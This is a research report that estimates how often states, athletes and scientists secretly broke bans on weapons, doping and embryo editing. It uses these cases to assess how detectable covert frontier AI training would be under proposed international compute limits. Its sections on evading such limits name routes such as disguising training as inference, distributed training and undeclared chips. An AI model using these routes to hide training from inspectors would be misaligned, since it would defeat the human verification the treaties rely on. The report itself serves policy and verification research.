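# Covert development of banned technologies: how often it happened, how it was detected, and what that implies for secret AI training

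## The four bans and what covert AI training would mean

Covert development is work on a restricted technology that its developers hide from the people who enforce the restriction or rely on it. Governments have done this with biological and nuclear weapons, a scientist in China did it with edited human embryos, and athletes do it with drugs. These efforts range in scale from the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed tens of thousands of people, to the embryo experiment, which needed a small laboratory and access to a fertility clinic.

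This history is newly relevant because several groups now propose international limits on frontier AI training, the computation that produces a model at or near the highest capability of its time. A government or company might be able to evade such a limit by training a model in secret, so most of the proposals require strong verification. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) treats undeclared facilities, or "dark compute", as a critical challenge for these proposals.

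### What each ban forbids, and who broke it

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Its members, now nearly all the world's states, promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins in types or quantities that lack a justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", or the weapons to deliver them. A member may use a fermenter to grow anthrax for a vaccine but not for a warhead. Because such equipment is dual-use, with both permitted and prohibited uses, finding it does not establish what it is for. The convention has no verification system. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where five states hold a veto. Talks on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

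The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositary governments, and it violated the treaty from the day it took force. It developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, using a civilian pharmaceutical organization, Biopreparat, as cover. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons. All other members promise not to make or acquire any, and they accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts only ten states without a treaty commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons: the five recognized powers and five that belong to no nonproliferation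 treaty. The NPT lets states enrich uranium if they declare the material and open it to inspection, so in practice a violation often first appears as a failure to declare. Since 1997 the IAEA has also offered states an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work.

Iraq, an NPT member, ran hidden enrichment projects in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and by Baker's account it nearly developed a weapon. Libya, North Korea and Iran also hid nuclear work from the IAEA while they were NPT members.

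The ban that mattered for embryo editing was a national one. In 2003 China's health ministry forbade fertility clinics to manipulate the genes of human eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction. Guidelines from the same year allowed research on embryos for up to 14 days and prohibited implanting them afterwards. These rules applied to clinics and researchers in China, and hospital ethics committees did much of the checking. No criminal offense specifically covered editing embryos for reproduction.

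He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, used the gene-cutting tool CRISPR on embryos to try to make the resulting children resistant to HIV. One of his patients gave birth to twin girls in 2018. In 2019, a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally. China added a specific offense for such work to its criminal law only in 2021.

The World Anti-Doping Code, which took effect in 2004, is a set of sports rules, not a treaty. The World Anti-Doping Agency maintains it, sports federations and national agencies sign it, and it binds athletes who compete in those federations' events. The big North American professional leagues never signed it. The Code bans the substances and methods on a list that the agency revises every year, as well as evading tests and tampering with samples. Laboratories test urine and blood collected in and out of competition, and investigators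 pursue other evidence. An athlete whose sample contains a listed substance has generally committed a violation, even if unintentionally, unless a medical exemption applies.

In the largest known case under the Code, Russian officials protected doped athletes from detection between about 2011 and 2015. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, they swapped incriminating urine samples for clean ones. Lance Armstrong's cycling team hid its doping without a state's help for long enough that he won seven Tours de France. He was stripped of all seven titles in 2012.

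How much evidence it takes to prove a violation depends on how the ban is worded. One urine sample can be enough to prove doping, but finding a vial of anthrax does little to prove a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention without evidence of why its owner had it. A limit on AI training could resemble either ban, depending on whether it is defined by a measurable amount of computation or by the purpose of the work.

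### Secret work that broke no treaty

Israel began secretly building its reactor and plutonium plant at Dimona in the late 1950s, a decade before the NPT existed, and has never joined the treaty. Pakistan, also outside the treaty, hid the purpose of its enrichment plant at Kahuta. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in 1991.

Even for countries inside the treaty, the line between secrecy and violation can be fine. When an Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, the safeguards rules Iran then followed required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so keeping the unfinished plant secret was not in itself a breach. Iran did breach its obligations by failing to declare uranium imports and experiments.

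Whether to include such cases depends on what the evidence is for. A count of cheating should leave out Dimona, because Israel broke no promise by building it. But Dimona is useful evidence of how long a state can hide a large industrial plant, because its builders had to conceal the same construction, purchases and workforce as a treaty violator would.

### AI training: no ban yet, and one draft of a ban

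Anyone who trains a frontier model in secret today is, like Israel, not bound by a ban, because as of early December 2026 no binding international agreement prohibits or caps such training.

Diplomacy has come closer to the subject than it had a year earlier, though none of the reports cited here mentions a ceiling on training. After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), agreed to establish "minimum guardrails"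 for AI safety. The US Treasury secretary said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Company commitments do not fill the gap. The agreement that American AI executives signed with President Trump in September focused mainly on self-regulation, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026). On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to develop a multilateral framework within a year, according to *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (Xinhua, 2026).

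"Covert training" therefore has a definite meaning only under a hypothetical rule. The most detailed candidate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full text of a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The treaty has separate limits for computation and hardware.

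The first kind of limit is based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or elementary calculations, in a training run. The draft prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a member must report the run before it starts, hand over the code, give supervised access to the data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone may train freely below 10²² FLOP. Further training of models that predate the agreement has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP, because many powerful models are already publicly available.

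The hardware limit applies whether or not the chips are used for training. It is measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a specialized AI chip. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit by accident.

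Scher and colleagues chose 16 to fit the limits on computation. At realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the prohibited level. Someone with undeclared but lawful chips could therefore carry out a small unreported run, but a prohibited one would be impractical.

Other proposals are far more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. The prohibited level is 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the remaining two. A hidden training run that gravely violates one treaty could therefore require at most a license under another.

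### What a training run needs

The time a training run takes is the total number of operations divided by the number of chips times the useful speed of each. For its figures, MIRI assumes that chips calculate in a fast 8-bit format and work at half their peak rate. Under those assumptions, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The table applies that rate to larger clusters. The cooling figures and most of the power figures come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The power figure for the largest cluster comes from Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

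| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling equipment | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; everything fits in a 12-meter container | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
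| 100,000 | 130 MW | Industrial plant on a larger scale | Under 3 hours | 117 days |

Real runs would take longer than these times because of breakdowns and because large clusters lose efficiency. Each newer chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent, so the number of physical chips may be smaller than the number in the first column.

The runs in the two right-hand columns differ greatly in how hard they would be to hide. A run just large enough to violate MIRI's draft could be done in a shipping container over four months. Finishing a run a thousand times larger, at the limit set by the most permissive drafts, in the same time would require an industrial site with the electricity supply of a small city. Whether people claim that hidden training would be easy or nearly impossible often depends on which size of run they have in mind.

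The gap may also narrow as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. If that continued for four years, a model that now needs 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 10²⁴. This is one reason their draft restricts research as well as chips.

Staff are the remaining input. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. A single training run would need a small fraction of them, plus technicians to build and maintain the site.

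### A working definition of covert training

Covert training means a training run that exceeds an agreement's limit and is deliberately hidden from those who enforce or rely on that limit. Under MIRI's draft, this covers any hidden run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any unreported run above 10²² FLOP. Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents in an undeclared building would violate the draft's separate hardware rule. It creates the capacity for covert training before any training takes place.

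The operator of a declared data center could disguise a prohibited training run as permitted work, such as answering users' queries with an existing model, since the same chips do both. A violator could also use distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one model and exchange updates over a network. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that the growing success of this technique makes hidden computing harder to find. To close this loophole, MIRI's draft counts chips in different locations as a single cluster if their owner networks them to perform a task together.

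### Base rate, detection and delay

The base rate is the share of comparable actors that committed a violation, or the share of actor-years in which one occurred. Detection occurs when an outside party first has specific and correct evidence of the hidden work. Detection delay is the time from the start of that work to its detection.

Suppose that 100 states join a ban and outsiders learn of five violators. The base rate is 5 percent if outsiders catch every violator and about 10 percent if they catch half, but the list of known cases is the same either way. The rate also depends on the denominator. Over 50 years, five violators among 100 states amount to 5 percent of states, but only one new violation per thousand state-years.

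The same difficulty affects judgments about inspection. Baker found that the strongest widely used verification system for each type of nuclear treaty had "zero known major failures". That is encouraging, but a failure that nobody detected would not be in the record. For AI, the base rate of violations is not yet defined because there is no ban to violate. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist, which is an informed judgment rather than a count.

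The average delay before discovery among known cases tends to be too short, because it leaves out secrets that nobody has yet uncovered. It also depends on what counts as discovery. The United States voiced suspicion of the Soviet biological program in 1980, after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, brought specific evidence to Britain in 1989, and Yeltsin publicly admitted the program in 1992. Counted from the convention's entry into force, the delay is about five years to the suspicion, 14 to Pasechnik's evidence and 17 to the admission, and only the 14-year figure measures detection.

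People can also disagree about when an AI project starts. The final training run may last four months, but someone must first obtain the chips, arrange the power and prepare a site. If those preparations count as part of the project, outsiders have considerably longer to notice it than the run alone would allow.

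## How often states pursued banned weapons in secret

Seven states are known to have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons and then pursued them, about 4 percent of the states that joined on those terms. Among countries that built plants able to make the explosive material for a bomb, 68 percent built at least one in secret. The two figures measure different behavior in different groups of countries. Biological weapons programs are harder to count, because no inspectors look for them and much of the evidence comes from accusations by rival governments.

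### Biological programs before and after the ban

Carus (2017), in *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)*, found 23 states that had, probably had or possibly had a biological weapons program. The number active at one time ranged from zero in 1920 to possibly eight in 1990. Most programs were small and unsophisticated, and many were short-lived. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, counts at least 12 countries. The totals probably differ because Carus includes more doubtful cases.

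Many of the 23 broke no ban on development. Before the Biological Weapons Convention, the main international rule was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited using germ weapons in war but not making them. The United States, Britain, Canada, France and Japan all ran programs in those years and kept them secret for ordinary military reasons. The Soviet program ran both before and after the convention. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The Germy Paradox* (2019) dates it from 1925 to 1990, with a major expansion around 1970, just before the Soviet Union signed the convention.

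The number of programs may have peaked at eight in 1990, 15 years after the convention took force, but a state with a program then was not necessarily violating it. Iraq had signed the convention but not ratified it when it produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in the late 1980s. South Africa, by contrast, had been a full member for about six years when it started Project Coast, its chemical and biological program, in 1981.

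The main public list of suspects for more recent years comes from the United States. In its findings for 2024, the US State Department (2025) judged that two of the convention's 186 members, Russia and North Korea, had offensive programs and were violating the treaty. It assessed that Russia had absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it. The public evidence for this is mostly indirect: costly renovations at a military virology institute near Moscow, incomplete declarations, and a law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program.

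The department expressed concern about two more members, China and Iran, but did not find that either has a weapons program now. It assessed that China had an offensive program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, which would have overlapped with its membership, since China joined in 1984. The department acknowledged that it had difficulty distinguishing Iran's permitted medical and defensive research from prohibited work, and it did not know whether Iran's leaders had ordered scientists to keep a weapons option open.

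Two violators among 186 members is 1.1 percent. Counting every member with a known or suspected violation at any time adds China, Iran and South Africa, which raises the figure to 2.7 percent. These rates depend heavily on American intelligence, and the governments that the US government now accuses deny the charges. The US was wrong about Iraqi stockpiles, and in 2004, after that error became clear, it scaled back an earlier claim that Cuba had an offensive biological program.

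### Seven treaty members that sought the bomb

Researchers agree that ten states have acquired nuclear weapons but differ on how many tried. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) lists 31 countries that at least explored the idea and 17 that launched weapons programs. A summary of the paper on another institute's website gives 16 programs. The political scientist Vipin Narang counts 19 countries that tried to develop bombs, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*.

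The disagreements concern decisions that leaders made in private. Hymans's 2012 book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* lists 17 dedicated projects, meaning those that followed a decision to pursue the bomb. He leaves out Argentina, which an earlier dataset included, because his research found that it never had a weapons project. He includes Yugoslavia, which the same dataset classed as only exploring nuclear weapons, because President Tito directly ordered a weapons project in 1974.

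Using Bleek's data, Baker counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. The table combines his list with Hymans's dates for each project, which run to 2011.

| State | Ratified or joined treaty | Project began | Outcome | Years of pursuit as a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1969 | 1982 | Ended in 1991 | 9 |
| Syria | 1969 | 2001 | Ended in 2007 | 6 |
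| Iran | 1970 | 1985 | Unresolved in 2011 | 26 |
| Yugoslavia | 1970 | 1974 | Ended in 1987 | 13 |
| Libya | 1975 | 1970 | Ended in 2003 | 28 |
| South Korea | 1975 | 1970 | Ended in 1978 | 3 |
| North Korea | 1985 | 1980 | Left the treaty in 2003 and succeeded in 2009 | 17 |

Some of these dates are open to dispute. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, which would cut its total from 26 years to 18. Hymans dates North Korea's success to its 2009 test because he regards its first test, in 2006, as a failure.

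### Choosing the denominator

The treaty has about 185 members apart from the five recognized nuclear powers, so seven violators amount to 3.8 percent. This figure is suitable for estimating how often states break such a promise, but it is a poor guide to how a state with the means to break it will behave, because most members never came close to having the means.

A country needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium to make a nuclear bomb. Enrichment plants raise the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Sixty-nine countries, including Jamaica, have operated a research reactor, which is a fairly low technical hurdle. Of these, 31 began building at least one enrichment or reprocessing plant between 1939 and 2012, and 21 of the 31 (68 percent) started at least one without the outside world knowing.

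The figure measures how often states that build this equipment hide some of it. It is not a rate of cheating, because the 31 include all ten states that acquired nuclear weapons, and several of those built their plants before the treaty existed or never joined it. Countries with purely civilian plants, such as the Netherlands, tended to build them openly. Twenty-two of the 31 had at least some military purpose and 21 built in secret, so secrecy was close to normal for states that wanted a bomb or the option of one.

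The rate for treaty members with the relevant technology falls between these extremes. Excluding the five recognized nuclear powers, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, leaves 23 of the 31 countries. Six of Baker's seven violators are among those 23, a rate of about 26%. The seventh, Syria, was building a reactor but had no known plant of either kind.

| Question | Calculation | Share |
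|---|---|---|
| How many non-nuclear-weapon members pursued the bomb? | 7 of about 185 | 4% |
| How many did so among members that built enrichment or reprocessing plants? | 6 of 23 | 26% |
| How many countries with a research reactor secretly built such a plant? | 21 of 69 | 30% |
| How many countries that built such plants hid at least one? | 21 of 31 | 68% |

For a limit on AI training, the 26 percent is more relevant than the 4 percent, because only a few states have enough advanced chips to train a frontier model. Even a treaty with 185 members could depend on the conduct of those few. But the 26 percent probably overstates the risk that one of them will cheat. Libya and Iraq were in the group of 23 because they built enrichment equipment to get a bomb. States buy AI chips for many commercial reasons, so owning them is much weaker evidence of an intention to cheat.

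The nuclear record could also understate the risk of cheating, because states chose whether to join the treaty. Bunk, a website on American history, lists Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa among the states with active weapons programs that initially stayed out (Hymans would not include Argentina). The programs of the states keenest to keep the nuclear option therefore did not count as cheating. If diplomatic pressure brought reluctant states into an AI agreement, more of its members might cheat.

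### Violations per year of membership

An inspection agency needs to know how many violators to expect at any one time, so a rate per state-year is more useful than the share of members that ever cheated.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a few dozen members when it entered into force in 1970 and nearly 190 by 2000. A rough estimate of 140 non-nuclear-weapon members on average between 1970 and 2011 gives about 6,000 state-years of membership. The violators' years of pursuit, listed in the last column of the table, add up to 102. These members spent about 1.7 percent of their time in the treaty pursuing a bomb. At that rate, a treaty with 185 members would have about three violators in a typical year.

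Only four projects began after a state had joined the treaty, since Libya, South Korea and North Korea had started theirs earlier. That is one new violation for every 1,500 state-years, or roughly one every eight years with 185 members. The biological cases follow the same pattern. The Soviet program was decades old when the convention took effect, and according to the State Department, China and North Korea also had programs when they joined.

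The risk of cheating may therefore be greatest on the day a new agreement takes effect. Under an AI treaty, the equivalent of North Korea's existing project would be a stock of chips that a member omitted from its first declaration. Inspectors who looked only for new purchases and construction would miss it.

### How the secret programs ended

*Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) groups states that pursue nuclear weapons by strategy. "Sprinters", such as the United States and China, were large countries that could build a bomb quickly and independently. "Hedgers", such as Japan, keep the technical option open without deciding to build a bomb. States in "sheltered pursuit" rely on a powerful ally to tolerate their program, as Israel relied on the United States. A state that wants the bomb but cannot build it quickly and independently, and has no such ally, must become a "hider"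 and develop it in secret.

Narang told MIT that most states that hide their nuclear weapons programs "get caught along the way", and he named Libya, Iraq and Syria. Israeli jets destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007, when in his judgment it was within weeks of completion. He says only South Africa succeeded. It did not reveal its arsenal until 1993, after dismantling it. American officials had suspected a program, and Foreign Minister Pik Botha had told them in 1981 that South Africa's nuclear capacities were expanding, but they had little concrete information.

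South Africa's success did not violate the treaty, because the country had not yet joined. And it counts as the only success because of how Narang categorizes programs. Israel and Pakistan hid their work too, but he classes them as sheltered because a great power chose not to stop them. His finding therefore applies only to states without a protector, which seldom finish a secret program. That offers little reassurance about the United States or China, which lead in AI and would be hard to coerce even if others caught them cheating on a training limit.

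Hymans's data cover both open and secret nuclear weapons projects. All seven projects launched before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten launched in 1970 or later, only those of Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. Pakistan and South Africa were not members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty when they got the bomb, and North Korea had announced its withdrawal.

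Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, gives the treaty only a small share of the credit for the decline, because inspections and export controls were weak until the early 1990s and projects had slowed down well before then. The IAEA and Western intelligence services did not know about Iraq's project until the 1991 Gulf War. He attributes the decline mainly to bad management by leaders in countries with weak institutions, who interfered in technical decisions and promoted loyal people over competent ones. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. Hymans therefore rejects the common view, which Baker shares, that Iraq was close to a weapon. China, which was poor and in political turmoil, succeeded in nine years under a general who deferred to his experts.

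Seventeen cases are too few to settle whether Hymans is right, and mismanagement is easier to find in a project that failed. Secrecy may also have contributed to the failures. Hymans notes that Iraq came to depend on unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers, a likely problem for any buyer who cannot shop openly. Still, if his explanation is even partly right, the failure rate of secret nuclear programs is weaker evidence about detection than it seems. A government that hid a training run inside a well-run AI laboratory would have the kind of staff and management that Iraq lacked.

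### What the counts leave out

Until 2003, Iran pursued an organized effort to build nuclear weapons called the Amad Plan. In early 2018, Israeli agents removed a large archive of the plan's documents from a warehouse in Tehran. Albright and Burkhard's *Unknown Amad Sites, Prior to the Nuclear Archive Seizure* compares the archive with what Western intelligence and the IAEA had known before, which gives one measure of how much outsiders can miss.

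Of 20 main sites, nine had been completely unknown to outsiders. They knew that three others existed but not where they were, and they knew the location and some of the activities of seven. The location of the last site is still unknown. These gaps remained even though Iran had been under intense scrutiny for more than 15 years.

Two of the nine unknown sites were tunnel complexes visible in commercial satellite images, but outsiders did not know they belonged to a weapons program. One of them, Al Ghadir, was already well known as Fordow, which Western governments exposed in 2009 as a secret enrichment plant. Albright and Burkhard still count it as missed because outsiders learned only from the archive that the Amad Plan had started it to make weapons-grade uranium.

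Iran was already on the list of violators, but the archive showed that governments can be right about the existence of a program and still miss about half of its main sites. Similarly, evidence that a state was training a prohibited AI model would not necessarily lead inspectors to the data center.

A count can also miss whole programs, at least for a time. The dataset Hymans used was published in 2004 and did not include Syria. He dates Syria's project to 2001, but it became known only in 2007. Lists of violators are therefore least complete for the most recent years.

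Baker argues that few nuclear programs remain entirely unknown. States want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, and a weapon that nobody knows about provides neither, so a government that builds one has reason to reveal it. Of the ten states that acquired the bomb, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. New leaders and changed interests have also led to varying degrees of disclosure about past secret programs in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya.

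The argument about deterrence applies best to programs that succeed. A state that tries for several years and gives up has no weapon to display and may want to avoid embarrassment. Any programs that remain unknown are probably small, abandoned or recent.

Biological weapons fit Baker's reasoning much less well. A state that wants germs for sabotage or assassination gains from denying that it has them, and Carus found that many programs served covert operations or other limited purposes. The Soviet program was enormous, but Moscow did not publicize it as a deterrent.

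Changes of leadership have revealed some biological programs, but not reliably. South Africa's program became known after apartheid ended. Russia left much of its program undisclosed after Yeltsin's admission, and its military biological sites remain closed to outsiders. China has filed the convention's voluntary annual declarations since 1989 without mentioning the program that the State Department attributes to it. Inspectors are unlikely to uncover such programs soon, because talks in 2025 on strengthening the convention ended in procedural deadlock, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

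Cheating would be common among all treaty members only if many programs had gone undiscovered. If outsiders had missed as many nuclear violators as they found, the total would be 14, or about 8 percent of members. But among the 23 states with enrichment or reprocessing plants, six more violators would raise the rate from 26 to 52 percent.

A secretly trained AI model would resemble a biological weapon more than a nuclear one in this respect. Its owner could use it for research, espionage or cyberattacks without revealing that it existed, and might lose the advantage by announcing it. But a government that wanted prestige or deterrence from its model would have to reveal at least some of what it could do.

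## How often athletes and scientists broke bans in secret

Researchers can survey athletes anonymously about doping, which they cannot do with governments about secret weapons programs. Surveys at two international competitions in 2011 estimated that between 11 and 57 percent of athletes had doped in the past year, depending on the event and the method. Worldwide, less than 1 percent of drug tests come back positive. No comparable survey exists for embryo editing. Outsiders know of only one scientist who broke that ban, so the true rate of violations could fall within a very wide range.

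### How to ask about doping without exposing anyone

Athletes who admit to doping risk a ban, so few admit it when asked directly. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of German athletes in which 0.2 percent admitted doping in answer to a direct question. The figure was 6.8 percent under a method that hid individual answers.

Many of these protective methods are forms of randomized response, a technique from 1965. In one common version, each athlete randomly gets either a question about doping or a harmless one, such as whether a relative's birthday falls in the first half of the year. Only the athlete knows which question they got, so a "yes" does not incriminate them. The researchers know how often each question comes up, so they can estimate the doping rate for the whole group.

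Suppose an athlete answers the doping question with probability p and otherwise answers the harmless question, for which a known share q of people say "yes". Then:

observed share of "yes" = p × doping rate + (1 − p) × q

Solving for the unknown gives:

doping rate = (observed share of "yes" − (1 − p) × q) / p

If researchers survey 900 athletes with p equal to two-thirds and q equal to one-half, about 600 will answer the doping question. The other 300 will answer the birthday question, and about 150 of those will say "yes". If the researchers count 270 "yes" answers, about 120 must have come from the 600 athletes who answered the doping question, so the doping rate is 20 percent.

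This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 900 truthful answers to a direct question, an estimate of 20 percent would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points either way, compared with about 4.5 points with randomized response. The method also relies on athletes following the instructions, and the main dispute about doping rates is over whether they did.

### The 2011 surveys and the argument over them

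*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) used this method at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and at the Pan-Arab Games, a multi-sport event in Doha, Qatar. The researchers approached 1,290 athletes in Daegu and 1,030 in Doha, and 93 percent agreed to take part at each event.

Each athlete used a tablet computer and thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether it was in the first half of the year. If it fell after the 10th, the athlete answered whether they had "knowingly violated anti-doping regulations" in the past 12 months by using a prohibited substance or method. The probability of getting the doping question (p) was therefore 0.671, and the probability that a truthful answer to the birthday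 question was "yes" (q) was about 0.5.

The estimated doping rate was 43.6 percent in Daegu (95 percent confidence interval 39.4–47.9) and 57.1 percent in Doha (52.4–61.8). Some athletes answered so quickly that they may have tapped "yes" without reading the question. The researchers removed the fastest 30 percent or more of responses and regard the resulting estimates, 30–31 percent in Daegu and 45–49 percent in Doha, as lower bounds.

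As a check, the researchers also asked athletes in Doha about vitamins and other dietary supplements in the same way. The result, 70 percent, matched earlier research on elite athletes.

Petróczi, who had worked on that study, later published another survey from the same two events. Athletes saw four statements about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many of the five were true. From these totals, Petróczi and colleagues estimated that 21.2 percent of athletes in Daegu had doped (interval 9.7 to 32.7) and 10.6 percent in Doha (1.8 to 19.4). The same 1,203 athletes in Daegu completed both surveys.

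Petróczi and colleagues suggest that missing birth records may have inflated the higher figures, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In some countries many births go unrecorded, and officials enter January 1 on forms. An athlete who thought of someone with that date would get the harmless question and answer "yes". About 22 percent of the athletes in Daegu would have had to choose such a person for this alone to turn a true rate of 21.2 percent into 43.6 percent. In Doha the figure would be about 41 percent.

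Evasion is a more plausible cause. An athlete who wants to avoid the doping question, whether guilty or not, can think of a different birthday. Half of those who switch will answer "yes", which pulls the estimate toward 50 percent. Petróczi and colleagues cite a survey of British club athletes with a similar gap, in which the birthday method gave an estimate of 55.4 percent and the counting method gave 12.8 percent. The higher figure is hard to believe for club athletes. But switching alone cannot push an estimate above 50 percent, so it does not fully explain the original Doha result.

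The counting method also has a serious problem. In Doha it put supplement use at 8.6 percent, although about 37 percent of 653 athletes selected for drug tests reported taking supplements in the preceding days. In *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) argue that athletes lost count because they had to keep the total in their heads. When the researchers allowed for such errors, the same answers fitted doping rates of 36.7 percent in Daegu and 39.9 percent in Doha about equally well. They also stress that Petróczi and colleagues did not reanalyze the answers behind the original, higher estimates.

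We cannot tell from the survey answers which model is right, but blood samples provide a check that does not depend on athletes' honesty. Almost every athlete in Daegu gave blood. *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* (Faiss, Saugy and colleagues, 2020) combined seven measurements from each sample into a score. It compared the scores of 569 endurance athletes with simulated scores for a clean population and for one taking small doses of EPO, a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells. The athletes' scores lay 18 percent of the way from the clean population to the doped one, which implies that about 18 percent were blood doping (interval 14 to 22). At the 2013 championships in Moscow, the estimate was 15 percent (12 to 19).

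This method also rests on assumptions. Training at altitude changes the blood too, and the researchers had no record of which athletes had trained at altitude before Daegu, so they assumed half of the endurance athletes had. Blood doping is only one kind of doping, so total doping among these athletes could well have been higher.

| Evidence from 2011 | Daegu | Doha |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday survey, all answers (Ulrich and colleagues) | 43.6% | 57.1% |
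| Birthday survey without the fastest answers (Ulrich and colleagues) | 30–31% | 45–49% |
| Counting survey (Petróczi and colleagues) | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Counting survey, allowing for miscounts (Ulrich and colleagues) | 36.7% | 39.9% |
| Blood doping, endurance athletes only (Faiss and colleagues) | 18% | No estimate |
| Positive drug tests at the event | 0.5% (2 of 440) | 3.6% (24 of 670) |

Most of this evidence fits a doping rate between 20 and 45 percent in Daegu. The rate in Doha is much less certain. Drug tests were positive more often in Doha than in Daegu, which fits the birthday survey's higher figure for Doha, but the athletes there may also have been less skilled at avoiding detection.

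Rates appear to be lower among competitive athletes in general. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies with about 46,000 participants. It estimated that 14.1 percent of competitive athletes in samples covering several sports had doped in the past year (interval 8.9 to 21.1). Most of the studies were European, and the competitors ranged from schoolboys to international athletes. In the studies that measured it, an average of 29 percent of respondents did not follow the survey's instructions. Petróczi and three of her co-authors on the counting survey also worked on this review.

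### Why so few drug tests are positive

According to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*, laboratories analyzed 288,865 samples for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) system in 2023 and reported a prohibited substance in 0.80 percent of them, up from 0.77 percent in 2022. This rate is per sample, and many athletes give several a year. The International Testing Agency (ITA), which runs testing for more than 75 sports bodies, collected about 44,400 samples from 17,200 athletes in 2024, an average of 2.6 each.

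The share of tests that come back positive also depends on how well the tests work. If there are no false positives, it equals the share of athletes who dope multiplied by the chance that a doper's sample tests positive. A 1 percent positive rate could therefore mean that 1 percent of athletes dope and the tests catch all of them, or that half dope and each test has a 2 percent chance of catching a doper.

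The surveys and blood data suggest something closer to the second situation. Many substances leave the body quickly, especially in small doses, so a test has to come at the right time to detect them. Laboratories also set strict standards of proof to avoid accusing innocent athletes, so they miss some guilty ones. However, some positive results come from accidental use or from athletes with medical permission.

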